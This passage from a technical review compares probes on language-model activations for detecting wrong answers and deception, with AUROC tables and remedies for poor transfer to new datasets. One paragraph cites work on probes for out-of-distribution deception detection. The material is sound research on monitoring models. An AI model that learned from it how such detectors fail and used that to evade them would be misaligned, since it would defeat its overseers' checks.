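| Llama, HaluEval | 0.710 | 0.630 | 0.633 | 0.597 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.678 | 0.661 | 0.649 | 0.589 |
| Qwen, HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.643 | 0.612 | 0.671 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.573 | 0.595 | 0.591 | 0.672 |

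The MLP did best in five of the six tests, but on PopQA with Qwen the simplest linear map was clearly better. The MLP had also been better on TriviaQA, and in four of the six tests its lead over the Fisher discriminant was smaller on the new data. The appended "True" or "False" may favour nonlinear maps here, as it may have on TriviaQA. On PopQA, the models often asked for clarification and the automatic marking counted this as a wrong answer, so "wrong" has a slightly different meaning there.

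Nonlinear maps had no advantage in other comparisons. Azizian and colleagues fitted 16 small neural networks, plus a layer that selects which of them to use for each answer, to six tasks. On the seventh task, this system did no better than a linear probe fitted to the same six. When Dubanowska and colleagues fitted classifiers to RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a random forest scored 0.50, an MLP 0.55 and logistic regression 0.51. The tool-calling and citation studies used only linear probes, so they can't show whether a nonlinear map would transfer better to new kinds of error.

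### Remedies

A few labels from the new dataset provide limited help. Lee and colleagues adapted probes for Mistral-7B with 500 labelled answers from the target dataset. The adapted probes had an average AUROC of 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes fitted to the target dataset in the usual way, so their margin above chance was just under half as large. A designer with 500 labels should also try fitting a new probe to them alone, because adding source data may worsen performance when its direction is nearly perpendicular to the target's.

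Lee and colleagues also suggest combining reference directions from several datasets, but they did not test this. Azizian and colleagues tried something very similar, combining the directions of six tasks with weights chosen using labelled answers from the seventh. The result was worse than a probe fitted directly to the seventh task. Only six weights and a constant had to be estimated, so a shortage of labels is an unlikely cause. The best direction for the seventh task therefore probably lies partly outside the span of the other six.

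Probes that Azizian and colleagues fitted to six tasks together still lost a lot of accuracy on the seventh. A single probe fitted to all seven tasks did nearly as well as the seven specialised ones, so mixing tasks helps mainly when the designer can include the kinds of question the detector will be used on.

A designer can instead try to remove directions specific to the source data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that a few well-chosen principal components let a probe nearly match one trained on the new data. To choose the components without the new labels, they had a language model look at the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and judge whether the component reflected deception in general. This closed 78% of the gap on one dataset and 25% on another. Simply keeping the components with the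 most variance can reduce performance. When Bhandari and colleagues kept the top 64 of 2,304 for Gemma, AUROC fell from 0.745 to 0.732 on HaluEval and dropped further on PopQA, from 0.653 to 0.585.

Other remedies change the score. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues compared each answer with six copies with the number slightly changed, and measured how unusual the original's score was among them. This cancels differences between subjects and raised the hidden score's AUROC on small errors from 0.56 to 0.96. But the model must process seven texts instead of one, and the answer must be easy to alter. *TriLens* (2026) uses the uncertainty of the next-token prediction that each layer's representation would give. Over 12 transfers between datasets, these features averaged 0.848, compared with 0.678 for an older neural-network probe on the representation.

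If the projection can't be improved, the designer can set a more cautious threshold. Azizian and colleagues aimed to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on a task that the probe was not fitted to. They compared the default threshold with thresholds set by ordinary conformal prediction and by a stricter version for multiple tasks.

| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, average | Level exceeded in a fifth of tests | Correct answers accepted |
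|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Ordinary conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task conformal | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The ordinary method met the target on average but missed it badly on some tasks, because its guarantee depends on new errors resembling the calibration errors. The stricter method usually stayed below 30%, but it rejected about three quarters of the correct answers.
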